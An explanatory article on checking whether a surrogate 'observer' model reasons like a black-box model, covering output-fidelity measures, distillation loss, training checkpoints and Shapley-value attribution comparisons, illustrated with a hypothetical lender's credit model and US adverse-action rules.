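# Testing an explanation by comparing how an observer model and a black-box model reason

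## What the comparison is and what it is meant to show

A black-box model is a machine-learning model whose workings are secret or too complicated to understand. A common way to explain such a model is to train a second model, the observer, to reproduce its outputs, and then study the observer instead. The explanation applies to the black-box model only if the two models reach their outputs in a similar way. Analysts test this by comparing which inputs each trained model depends on, how it encodes those inputs, and how its outputs change when they alter parts of it.

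A hypothetical lender scores loan applications with a model bought from a vendor. The vendor keeps the model's workings private, but the lender has a file of past applications with the model's decision on each. A compliance officer uses the file to train a small decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions. The tree agrees with the vendor's model on 97% of applications. When a refused applicant asks why, the officer follows the applicant's details down the tree and finds that it refuses them for having spent less than a year in their current job.

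Now suppose the vendor's model ignores employment and marks down people who have recently moved to the area. People often move because they have changed jobs, so the two nearly always occur together in the file, and a tree that splits on either one fits the decisions about equally well. The officer's answer is wrong, and the 97% figure would not reveal it. The applicant stays in the job for another year, moves to a cheaper flat in the next town, applies again and is refused again.

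In the United States that wrong answer would also be a legal problem. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* lists short residence and a recent change of employment as separate examples. The official commentary on the Act's Regulation B requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this to black-box models in a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, and added in an endnote that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. The Bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn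 Guidance*. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, though, and the 2026 amendments to Regulation B concern other provisions, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*.

### The step that needs its own evidence

The officer reasoned that because the tree matches the model's decisions and people can read the tree, what they read there is true of the model. In the example, both premises hold but the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise that the tree and the vendor's model reach their decisions in similar ways. Comparing their reasoning is meant to provide evidence for that premise.

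Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) carried out a real audit of this kind in *Distill-and-Compare*. They studied Lending Club, an online lender that published its risk ratings along with its loan records. They did not know what type of model the company used or what its inputs were, and they could not query it. They trained an observer on the ratings of loans from 2007 to 2011, using a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, so that a reader can plot every contribution. They also trained a companion model of the same type on actual defaults. In the companion model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007–2008, around the subprime crisis, than it did later. In the observer, the corresponding effect was much smaller. Tan and colleagues suggested that Lending Club might update its model cautiously, with some lag. Like the compliance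 officer, they used the observer's curves to draw a conclusion about the company's model.

The step sometimes succeeds. The same team tried the method on a published formula for scoring police stops in New York, which gives three features the weights 3, 1 and 1. Trained on 126,457 scored records with 40 features, the observer recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The team also tried it on a Chicago Police risk score. The department had released 16 features and said that the score used only 8 of them. The observer gave no importance to the other 8, even though they were useful to a model trained on real outcomes. These results are good but limited, because the New York formula was a plain sum, which this kind of observer can express exactly, and the Chicago check relies on the department's own account of its model. We can't learn much from either about a lender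 whose model might have any form.

A recent medical test was less reassuring, because a close overall match between observer and model did not guarantee that the specific statements accompanying it were correct. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave a language model query access to 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. In each run, it had to write an observer and list the problems it saw in the audited model. On average, the observers accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the audited models' outputs. Yet of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check on the audited models, 60% failed the check. Most of these failures described something real but smaller than the threshold set in advance, though the program could not find 15% of the checkable problems in the models at all.

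Liu and Yang could catch the errors because they could query the models. Some of the claims people draw from an observer are about behaviour, such as "the score drops when the applicant has recently changed jobs", and anyone who can query the black box can test those directly. The compliance officer could have done so by changing the job history on an application, leaving the address alone, and running it again. This test isn't possible with only a file of old decisions.

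### The basic terms

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers. It takes inputs, such as an applicant's income, debts and months at the current address, and computes an output, such as a risk score. During training, software measures how far the model's outputs are from target values and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error. The targets for an ordinary credit model are what borrowers went on to do, while the targets for an observer are the black box's outputs, including its mistakes.

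Convergence is the point at which further training no longer lowers the error, though the error may still be large. Tan and colleagues found this with COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They tried four kinds of observer, from a linear model to a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), and all four ended with typical errors between 2.00 and 2.11 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding 3,000 people to the training data lowered the best error only to 1.98. They concluded that the data probably lacked features that COMPAS used, in which case no observer trained on those data could have copied it well.

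An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. The simplest way to compute this score is to remove or neutralise the feature, run the model again and record how much the output changes. A neural network computes in layers, and at each layer the input is encoded as a list of numbers called activations. This list is the network's internal representation of the input at that layer. Inputs that the network handles alike tend to have similar representations.

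The literature has several names for the observer. Tan and colleagues call it a "student" or "mimic" and the black box the "teacher". Liu and Yang call it a "surrogate", and "proxy" also occurs. These terms do not always mean the same thing. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) use "surrogate" for a model that is designed to be readable by people. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) use it for an open language model that stands in for a closed one. Such a model is not readable at a glance, and it is not trained on the closed model's outputs.

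### Three questions that people run together

Output fidelity is the extent to which the observer's outputs match the black box's on a stated set of inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from full equivalence, where the observer *g* and the black box *h* satisfy *g*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every input *x* in the domain. A percentage like the compliance officer's 97% measures agreement on a finite set.

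An explanation may not describe the observer accurately. This is hardly a problem with a small tree, because the tree is the explanation, but it quickly becomes one as observers grow. The observers in Liu and Yang's test had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs, while a human analyst's version had 42. A reader can't take in 128 terms at once and has to summarise them, and the summary can misdescribe the observer even before anyone compares it with the black box. If the observer is a neural network, the reader needs attributions or some other tool to explain it, and that tool has errors of its own.

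The comparison tests whether the observer reasons like the black box, a property sometimes called internal fidelity. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) used the term for the similarity between the two models' attributions. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review that sorted evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, gave internal fidelity its own entry and defined it as the similarity in how the two models justify their predictions. Researchers typically measure it by explaining both models on the same inputs, often with Shapley values, and counting how many of the top-ranked features coincide. They can also compare counterfactuals, which are changes to an input that would flip each model's decision.

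The review by Dembinsky and colleagues lists 34 papers under output faithfulness and 3 under internal faithfulness. It counted only papers that introduced a metric or a variant of one, so the counts show where researchers have developed new metrics but are weak evidence of which metrics are used in practice. Dembinsky and colleagues define fidelity in general as reflecting the model's "true reasoning" and include both groups under that definition, yet they warn in their entry on internal faithfulness that an observer can predict as well as the black box without relying on the same reasoning. They also found no metric for observers among those that test against a known right answer, and they think the likely reason is that several equally good observers may exist for one black box.

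A reader of the observer ultimately wants explanation fidelity, meaning an account that is true of how the black box reaches its outputs. That requires a good answer to both of the last two questions. The explanation is no use to the applicant if the tree works differently from the vendor's model or if the reader misunderstands the tree.

Müller and colleagues would reject this demand entirely. They borrow from constructive empiricism, a position in the philosophy of science on which a theory must fit everything observed but need not be true of what produces the observations. Their observer must reproduce every recorded output of the black box exactly, and its builders must revise it whenever a new observation disagrees. They do not claim that the black box follows the same rules. This position is consistent and may be enough for summarising behaviour, but it would not satisfy a rule that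 requires the factors the lender's model actually scored.

The comparison does not test whether the black box is right about the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found observers that closely matched a neural network but predicted the real data worse than a simple linear model trained directly on that data. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that a good observer may also reproduce the black box's errors.

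### What "the same reasoning" can mean

"Reasoning" is a loose word for what a model does, and a measurement has to put something definite in its place.

In the least demanding version, analysts check whether the two models rely on the same inputs by computing attributions for both and seeing how far they agree. Two models could pass this test and still combine income and debt in quite different ways. The test is still sufficient for the refused applicant, because the commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to name the real factors but not to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. Analysts generally have to run the black box on altered inputs to get its attributions. If they see only yes-or-no decisions, the results are coarse, because most single changes do not flip a decision and so appear to have no effect. Scores or output probabilities show smaller changes. Tan and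 colleagues had only Lending Club's published ratings, so they could not make this comparison with the company's model.

A second version of the comparison tests whether the two models arrange information similarly inside, placing the same applicants close together and the same applicants far apart. Analysts compare the models' representations, which requires access to the internal activations of both models and comparable layers in each. A decision tree has no layers, so the observer models that are easiest to read are poor candidates for this test.

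The most demanding version of the comparison requires both models to follow the same causal steps. If one component of the black box detects recent moves and passes the result on to the score, the observer should have a matching component, and disabling either one should have a corresponding effect. To test this, analysts have to inspect and change the internals of both models.

Chlenski and colleagues organise their tests for language models along similar lines and add the sensible rule that a test should use no more access to the black box than is needed to test the claim. Their comparisons of outputs and attributions need only the probabilities that some providers return with each answer, but this still excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families, which return none. They could compare internal mechanisms only between open models.

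When analysts can inspect a black box's internals, they can run every comparison, but they have less need of an observer because they can also study the black box directly. When the internals are closed, the observer is most useful, but analysts can run only the weaker comparisons. This tradeoff is less severe for a lender that built its own neural network, which is a black box only because nobody can follow how it works. The lender can compare the network with a readable observer on any input, and if the observer passes, the lender gains an understandable account of the network that direct access to millions of parameters did not provide. An outside auditor of a commercial model is limited to the weaker comparisons.

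## Training the observer and measuring how well it matches the outputs

To build an observer, an analyst picks a set of inputs, records the black box's output for each one and chooses a type of model for the observer. Software then adjusts the observer until further training no longer reduces the difference between its outputs and the recorded ones. The inputs deserve the most thought, because the observer can copy only the behaviour that those inputs produce in the black box.

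### Fresh queries and old logs

An analyst with query access can choose the inputs. The compliance officer could submit applications that combine a new job with an old address, and others that combine an old job with a new address. An observer would have to treat the two features differently to fit the model's answers. The lender's file contains very few such applications, and adding ten thousand more records like those already in it would hardly help.

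A log can also lack columns that the black box used, as the COMPAS data probably did. Tan and colleagues proposed a statistical test for such missing features. They also showed that training can distort the scale of a risk score, and that this distortion needs correcting before comparing the observer with a model of real outcomes.

Query access brings a different problem, because invented inputs may describe people who could not exist. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* tests this on census records with five numerical features, including capital gains and capital losses. Adding independent random noise to real records produced impossible values, mostly negative gains or losses, in 72.9% of cases. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. For a person with no gains and no losses, the noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is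 negative three-quarters of the time.

Drawing from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible values. But this method tends to reproduce the correlations in the file, so it would do little to help the compliance officer separate the effect of jobs from that of addresses. The officer needs applications that are unusual but possible, and may have to write them by hand.

Sending new queries to the black box during training also makes it harder for an observer to memorise its training data. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, trained small image classifiers to copy a large one. In some runs they computed the large model's outputs once and reused them. In others they cropped the images differently each time, sometimes blended them in pairs, and ran the large model on the altered versions. On a set of 1,020 flower photographs, reusing outputs gave a lower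 training loss but a less accurate small model. An analyst with a fixed log of outputs can't generate new ones, but can at least hold back part of the log and test the observer on it.

### Choosing the observer and the loss

A small tree is easy to read but may be too simple to copy the black box, while a large network may copy it well but be just as hard to read. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports how size affected copying in models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Compared with training the same student model without a teacher, training it on a larger teacher model's outputs reduced the gap between the two in all 30 pairings, by more than half on average. But a student with only a thousand parameters ended up as far from its teacher as if it had been trained without one.

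The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. If the black box returns a single score, the usual loss is the average squared difference between its score and the observer's. If the black box sorts inputs into classes, training on its decisions alone loses information, because refusal probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "refuse". When the full probabilities are available, the standard choice is the distillation loss, which *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed for compressing large models into small ones.

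Suppose the vendor's model sorts applications into approve, refer to a person and refuse. It computes a raw score *v* for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. With logits of 6, 2 and 0, the three probabilities at *T* = 1 are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At *T* = 4 they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, but the unlikely classes now have enough weight to affect training. The observer's logits *z* go through the same formula, at the same temperature, to give probabilities *q*. The loss for one input is then

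*T*² × Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

and training minimises its average over all the inputs. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes very large when the observer gives almost no probability to a class that the black box treats as likely. The factor *T*² is there because raising the temperature shrinks the training signal by roughly that amount.

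Hinton and colleagues showed that at very high temperatures, the signal for each class becomes proportional to *z*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ, provided that each model's logits average zero. Training then amounts to matching the logits, including those of classes to which the black box gives almost no probability. At lower temperatures, those classes have little effect on the loss, which can help a small observer. In the researchers' tests on handwritten digits, networks with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while for networks with 300 or more units, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well.

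The small probabilities can carry a lot of information. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train the small network. It could learn about 3s only from the probability that the large network gave to 3 for images of other digits. It still identified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they raised its baseline score for that class by an amount chosen using the test set.

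An analyst can use this loss without the vendor's logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by *T*. But if the vendor rounds to whole percentages, the 0.2% in the example becomes zero, and no temperature can recover it.

### Convergence without a match

A flat training loss shows only that training has stopped making progress. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to copy other networks with exactly the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. On handwritten digits, a small network chose the same label as the original on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a larger network's agreement with the original stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 extra synthetic training images. Agreement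 was 85.5% on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, and 86.5% on film reviews.

They then looked for the cause. More varied training images and a bigger student each helped only a little. Adding the correct answers to the training targets, a common practice in compression, generally failed to improve agreement and often reduced it. The main problem was that the students often disagreed with their teachers even on the training images. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, agreement on those images was 78.95% after 300 epochs (passes through the data) and only 83.3% after 5,000 epochs with one setting also changed.

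The most telling test started training from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training settled on a poor match. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So a near-perfect copy existed and training could reach it from nearby weights, but from an ordinary random start it got stuck at a worse match.

Later results from Beyer and colleagues look more encouraging. They trained for up to a million epochs, and the student's accuracy caught up with the teacher's on four smaller datasets. On ImageNet, the student in their longest run with the standard teacher reached 82.3%, compared with the teacher's 83.0%. However, they measured accuracy, not agreement with the teacher, and two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Longer training may also help less with language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that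 with a large amount of training text, distillation at best equalled ordinary training.

In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found that students tended to exaggerate their teachers' confidence across more than 20 settings. In the image tests, when a teacher gave its chosen label a low probability, the student usually gave that label an even lower one. In most of the language tests, students gave even higher probabilities where the teacher's were already high. This happened even when the two networks had the same architecture.

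They traced the effect to gradient descent, the usual training method, which picks up strong patterns in the data before weak ones, and they proved part of this explanation for linear regression. After time *t*, a model has captured a fraction 1 − exp(−λ*t*) of a pattern with strength λ. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, in which the weak patterns are already too faint, and then weakens them again. If each round of training captures 99% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one, the student ends up with 98% of the strong pattern and 25% of the weak one. The gap closes if the student trains for long enough, at least in the linear case. An observer that stops training early may therefore understate the black box's minor factors, including one that a refused applicant might need to know about.

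*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) varied how much data the student received. Agreement with the teacher always fell short of 100%, but the students that gained most in agreement also tended to gain most in accuracy. In image tests, their internal features also became more like the teacher's. These results qualify the view of Stanton and colleagues that a closer match often fails to make a better student, but they confirm that the match is imperfect.

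### Why one checkpoint is not enough

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Analysts usually explain the final checkpoint or the one with the lowest error on held-out data. This is risky because the model's internal workings may keep changing after the training loss has flattened.

The clearest examples come from small networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after a division. Such a network can fit all its training examples early but still fail on new ones for a long time, until its accuracy on them rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation, or grokking. By examining the weights, they found that a general method of calculation had been forming gradually while performance on the training examples seemed to have stopped improving. An analyst who explained the network at an early checkpoint would have described memorisation,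 and that description would later have become false with hardly any change in the training loss.

An observer of a credit model may not change in this way, but checking takes little effort. The analyst should save a checkpoint when the loss flattens, keep training for several times as long while saving a few more, and compare each one with the black box. If the outputs match equally well throughout but the observer's most important features change, the explanation depends on when the analyst stopped training. These checkpoints share a starting point, so this check doesn't replace training several observers from different starting points.

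### Scoring the match

The table gives four common measures of output fidelity. As before, *h* is the black box and *g* is the observer.

| Measure | Definition | What the black box must return |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement, *A* | share of inputs on which *g* and *h* choose the same label | decisions |
| Cohen's kappa | (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *C* is the agreement expected by chance | decisions |
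| *R*² | 1 − (average squared difference between *g* and *h*) / (variance of *h*) | scores |
| Average KL divergence | average of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ), usually at *T* = 1 | probabilities |

Higher is better for the first three, while a perfect match gives a divergence of zero. The chance level *C* is the agreement two models would reach if each assigned its labels at random in its usual proportions.

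Label agreement is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose the vendor's model approves 940 of 1,000 applications and refuses 60. An observer that approves everybody agrees with it 94% of the time but can't explain any of the refusals. A tree that refuses only 10 people, all of whom the vendor's model also refuses, has 95% agreement but misses 50 of the 60 refusals, which are the decisions the lender has to explain. Chance agreement for this tree is 0.94 × 0.99 + 0.06 × 0.01, or about 0.931, so its kappa is only 0.27. If the vendor's model refused about 3% of applicants, an observer that approved everybody would also reach the compliance officer's 97%.

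Agreement can also be high because both models are usually right. Two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if neither was trained to copy the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore also compared each teacher with a student that had copied a different teacher. These students often agreed with the teacher almost as much as its own student did.

The same caution applies to the figures in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026). Yaşar trained students on CIFAR-10, an easier set of pictures in ten classes, and found agreement between 95.3% and 95.5% for every combination of teacher, student and training method. But the models were all about 95% accurate, so they had to agree on at least roughly 90% of the images anyway. KL divergence did separate the training methods, though label agreement did not. It was 0.14–0.19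 for students trained to match their teacher's internal features and 0.21–0.28 for those trained to match its output probabilities.

*R*² also has a weakness, which Eshbaugh examined using the linearity score, the *R*² between a neural network and the best linear observer of it. A score near 1 means that a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces nearly all the variation in the network's outputs. The score was −0.01 on a curve that no straight line can follow, as it should be. It was 0.92 on medical insurance costs, which most people would call a good match.

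Eshbaugh then tested how well each model predicted the actual costs. The network had an *R*² of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the costs had 0.78, and the linear observer had 0.67. The network's advantage over the plain linear model must come from its nonlinear behaviour, which a linear observer can't copy. An observer can therefore account for 92% of the variation in a network's outputs and still miss the behaviour that made the network more accurate. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more broadly that a good retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation has succeeded.

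The observer's 0.67 is suspiciously low, though. If both linear models were the best fits to the same data, the gap between them would mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's *R*² from 0.87 to about 0.98. It seems more likely that part of the gap came from how the observer was fitted or tested.

### Where the score comes from

All these measures are averages over a set of inputs, and a different set can give a very different score. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* shows this with observers that each explain a black box around a single point. The black box was a small neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. Each observer was a logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, fitted to the network's decisions on 3,000 random points scattered around one location. There were 50 such locations, all where the network rated the two classes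 almost equally likely. Another 4,500 points were used for testing.

| Distance from the point to explain | Share of test points | Average squared difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| all distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The error near the point was twice the overall error, because most test points lay far from it, where the network was easier to copy. Training on probabilities instead of decisions made almost no difference.

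The paper also compares each observer with a reference that always gives the same probability. The observer's skill score is 1 minus its error divided by the reference's error, so an observer no better than the reference scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The average score was 0.74 over all distances but only 0.26 close to the point. In the loan example, the reference is approving everybody, which makes 60 errors. The tree makes 50, so its skill score is 1 − 50/60, or about 0.17.

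Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, also measure agreement over the whole input space. They calculate label agreement once on real test data and once on points spread evenly across the range of every feature. They compared heavily pruned decision trees with unpruned ones on 92 public datasets. The two scores were correlated (0.745), but on several datasets the trees agreed on more than 80% of the real data and less than 30% of the whole space. An observer with scores like these could mislead anyone who used it to predict how the black box's output would change if an applicant's circumstances changed.

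Some of those gaps may simply be due to pruning. Santos and colleagues chose the harshest pruning setting available, which can reduce a tree to little more than a constant guess. If most cases in a dataset share one label, such a tree would agree with almost any accurate model, just as approving everybody does in the loan example.

The whole-space score can't safely replace the score on real data either. Santos and colleagues say that two models that agree across the whole space must also agree on any sample from it, but in one of their own illustrations, two models agree on 95% of the space and differ by 12 percentage points in accuracy. They must therefore disagree on at least 12% of the test data, because the real cases cluster where the models differ. Evenly spread points also include many absurd ones, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. For a refused applicant, the most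 useful test inputs are real applications near the boundary between approval and refusal, plus realistic changes the applicant might make.

Even when scored on the right inputs, observers with nearly the same score can give different explanations. In its last experiment, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* trained linear observers to copy a random forest around each of 250 census records. Some observers trained on real neighbouring records, and others on versions with the values of some or all features shuffled between neighbours. Their average squared errors on held-out records were almost identical, between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet shuffling changed which feature had the largest weight for 16–20% of the 250 records, while just drawing a new sample of neighbours changed it for 8%.

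## Comparing which inputs each model relies on

An analyst can check whether an observer relies on the same inputs as the black box by comparing the two models' attributions, often using Shapley values. The result depends heavily on what the analyst substitutes for a feature to see how the model does without it, and this choice is easy to overlook.

### The Shapley value

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. In a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output for an applicant when only the features in the set *S* keep the applicant's values and other values fill in the rest. With *F* features in total, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

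φᵢ = Σ *w*(*S*) × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)], where *w*(*S*) = |*S*|! × (*F* − |*S*| − 1)! / *F*!

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The bracketed term is the change in output when feature *i* joins the set. The weight *w*(*S*) is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* if the features are added in a random order. So a feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. The values for all the features add up to the difference between the applicant's output and *v*(∅), the output when other values replace every feature.

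Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, from 1,024 for 10 features to over a million for 20. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi note in *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021) that the general-purpose method in SHAP, the standard software package, tries at most 2*F* + 2,048 sets by default. With more than 11 features it has to sample, so two runs on the same applicant can give different values. They explained each of 100 cases 50 times, on four datasets and with six types of model, and in some cases the most important features changed from run to run.

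The formula doesn't specify how to fill in the missing features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews the three most popular ways. Baseline filling uses a fixed reference value, such as the average. Marginal filling draws values from the data without regard to the remaining features. Conditional filling draws only from records that match the remaining features. Baseline and marginal filling set features independently of one another, so they can produce combinations that never occur in the data.

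### Two features that always match

The refused loan applicant had recently moved and changed jobs. Let *x*₁ be 1 for a recent move and −1 otherwise, and define *x*₂ the same way for a recent job change. Suppose half the applicants in the file have recently moved, and *x*₁ = *x*₂ for every applicant. The vendor's model computes *h*(*x*) = *x*₁ and the compliance officer's tree computes *g*(*x*) = *x*₂, where a higher output means higher risk. The two models therefore give identical outputs on every record. Both features average zero, so zero is a natural baseline.

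The applicant is at (1, 1). With independent filling, adding *x*₁ always raises the output of the vendor's model from 0 to 1, and adding *x*₂ never changes it. The vendor's model therefore has attributions (1, 0), while the tree has (0, 1). These attributions suggest that the two models rely on entirely different inputs. Their cosine similarity, which measures whether they point in the same direction, is 0, and the straight-line distance between them is √2, or about 1.41.

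Everybody in the file who has recently changed jobs has also recently moved, so with conditional filling, the job change alone is enough to put the vendor's model at 1. Whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. The same is true of the tree, and the two models' attributions now match exactly, at (0.5, 0.5).

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses linear models to show this sharing of credit. In one example, a feature with a weight of zero had as high a conditional value as a feature the model used.

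*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists following cause and effect as another common way to fill in values. If changing jobs makes people move but not the reverse, setting *x*₂ to 1 also sets *x*₁ to 1, while setting *x*₁ leaves *x*₂ at its average of zero. The vendor's model then gets (0.5, 0.5) and the tree gets (0, 1), so the two models now partly agree.

| How missing features are filled in | Vendor's model | Tree | Cosine similarity | Distance |
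|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Conditionally | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Causally, if job changes lead to moves | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The names of these options are inconsistent. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* uses "interventional" for the causal version, but the SHAP package's "interventional" option fills in missing features from a background dataset, independently of the features that are present. Two analysts could both report "interventional" values and get different results for the same pair of models.

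*InstaSHAP* uses conditional filling throughout, arguing that baseline and marginal filling overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. That may be a good reason when the aim is to learn about the data. But independent filling gives the right answer here, because the vendor's model and the tree differ only in their algebra, and the refused applicant needs to know which feature the lender's model scored.

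### What matching outputs already guarantee

The example is a special case of a general result. Suppose the black box and the observer have values *v*ₕ(*S*) and *v*₉(*S*) for each set of features, and that these never differ by more than *e*. Write *d*(*S*) for the difference *v*ₕ(*S*) − *v*₉(*S*). Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives

φᵢ(*h*) − φᵢ(*g*) = Σ *w*(*S*) × [*d*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *d*(*S*)]

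Each *d* lies between −*e* and *e*, so the part in square brackets lies between −2*e* and 2*e*. The weights add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of these brackets. The two Shapley values for any feature therefore differ by at most 2*e*.

With conditional filling, *d*(*S*) is the average difference in outputs over real records that match the applicant on the features in *S*. If the outputs never differ by more than *e* on real records, no such average can exceed *e*, and the bound follows. So two models whose outputs are close on real data must have similar conditional attributions, even if they work differently internally.

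A version of the bound also holds when the models match only on average. Averaging within groups of records can cancel differences but can't enlarge them, so across all records, the average gap in any feature's attribution is at most twice the average difference in outputs. Suppose the officer's tree agrees with the vendor's model on 97% of applications, and the outputs are 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. The average difference is then 0.03, and the average attribution gap for each feature is at most 0.06, even if the tree uses the wrong feature. The gap could be much larger for some refused applicants, but only if the two models' decisions also differ on applications that share some of their details. Comparing conditional attributions therefore adds little to measuring output fidelity well.

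This argument assumes that the analyst knows the conditional averages. But few applicants match on many features at once, so software has to estimate these averages from sparse data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to this sparsity and can be counterintuitive. A gap that the analyst sees may therefore come from the estimates.

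With independent filling, the bound applies only if the two models are also close on artificial mixtures, such as someone who has just moved but has held the same job for years. In the example, the models differ by a full point when one feature takes the applicant's value and the other takes the baseline. No such person is in the file, so agreement on the file doesn't limit this difference, and comparing which inputs each model relies on can reveal something new.

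An analyst who has only a log of past decisions can estimate the black box's conditional values by averaging the recorded outputs for similar applicants, but independent filling requires new queries to the black box.

Those queries raise the problem of impossible inputs again. If independent filling creates many applicants who could not exist, the gap may reflect behaviour that will never affect a real decision. When an analyst finds a gap, it's worth checking the mixtures that produced it. Differences on rare but possible applicants are good evidence that the models rely on different inputs, and they matter much more than differences on impossible ones.

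### Scoring the difference

Once both models have attributions, the analyst has to turn two lists of numbers per applicant into a score. ShapGAP, a measure designed for observer models, averages the distance between the two lists over all cases. Its Euclidean version uses straight-line distance, and its cosine version uses 1 minus the cosine similarity. In the two-feature example with independent filling, the Euclidean distance for this applicant is 1.41 and the cosine distance is 1.

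Another option is to count how many top features the two models share. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values*, Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris (2019) combined observer models with Shapley values and introduced such a measure, called Top j Similarity.

Other measures came from asking people what they look for. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and they usually looked at the top 5 to 10. Nineteen cared whether each feature pushed the output up or down, and 18 cared about the order of the top features. Sixteen checked the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers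 into six measures for comparing two explanations of the same model, but the formulas work equally well for comparing explanations of two different models.

| Measure | Calculation for one case | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(φᵢ(*h*) − φᵢ(*g*))² | whether one large difference or many small ones caused it |
| Cosine distance | 1 − Σφᵢ(*h*)φᵢ(*g*) / (‖φ(*h*)‖ × ‖φ(*g*)‖) | the overall size of each model's attributions |
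| Feature agreement (top-*k* overlap) | share of the top *k* features that both lists contain | order, sign and size |
| Rank agreement | share that both lists contain in the same position | sign, size and near misses |
| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | order and size |
| Signed rank agreement | share that both lists contain in the same position with the same sign | size and near misses |
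| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the rankings of chosen features | size, and sign if the ranking does |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of chosen features that both models put in the same order | how far apart the features in each pair are |

In these formulas, ‖φ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared attributions. The top *k* features are usually those with the largest attributions in absolute value.

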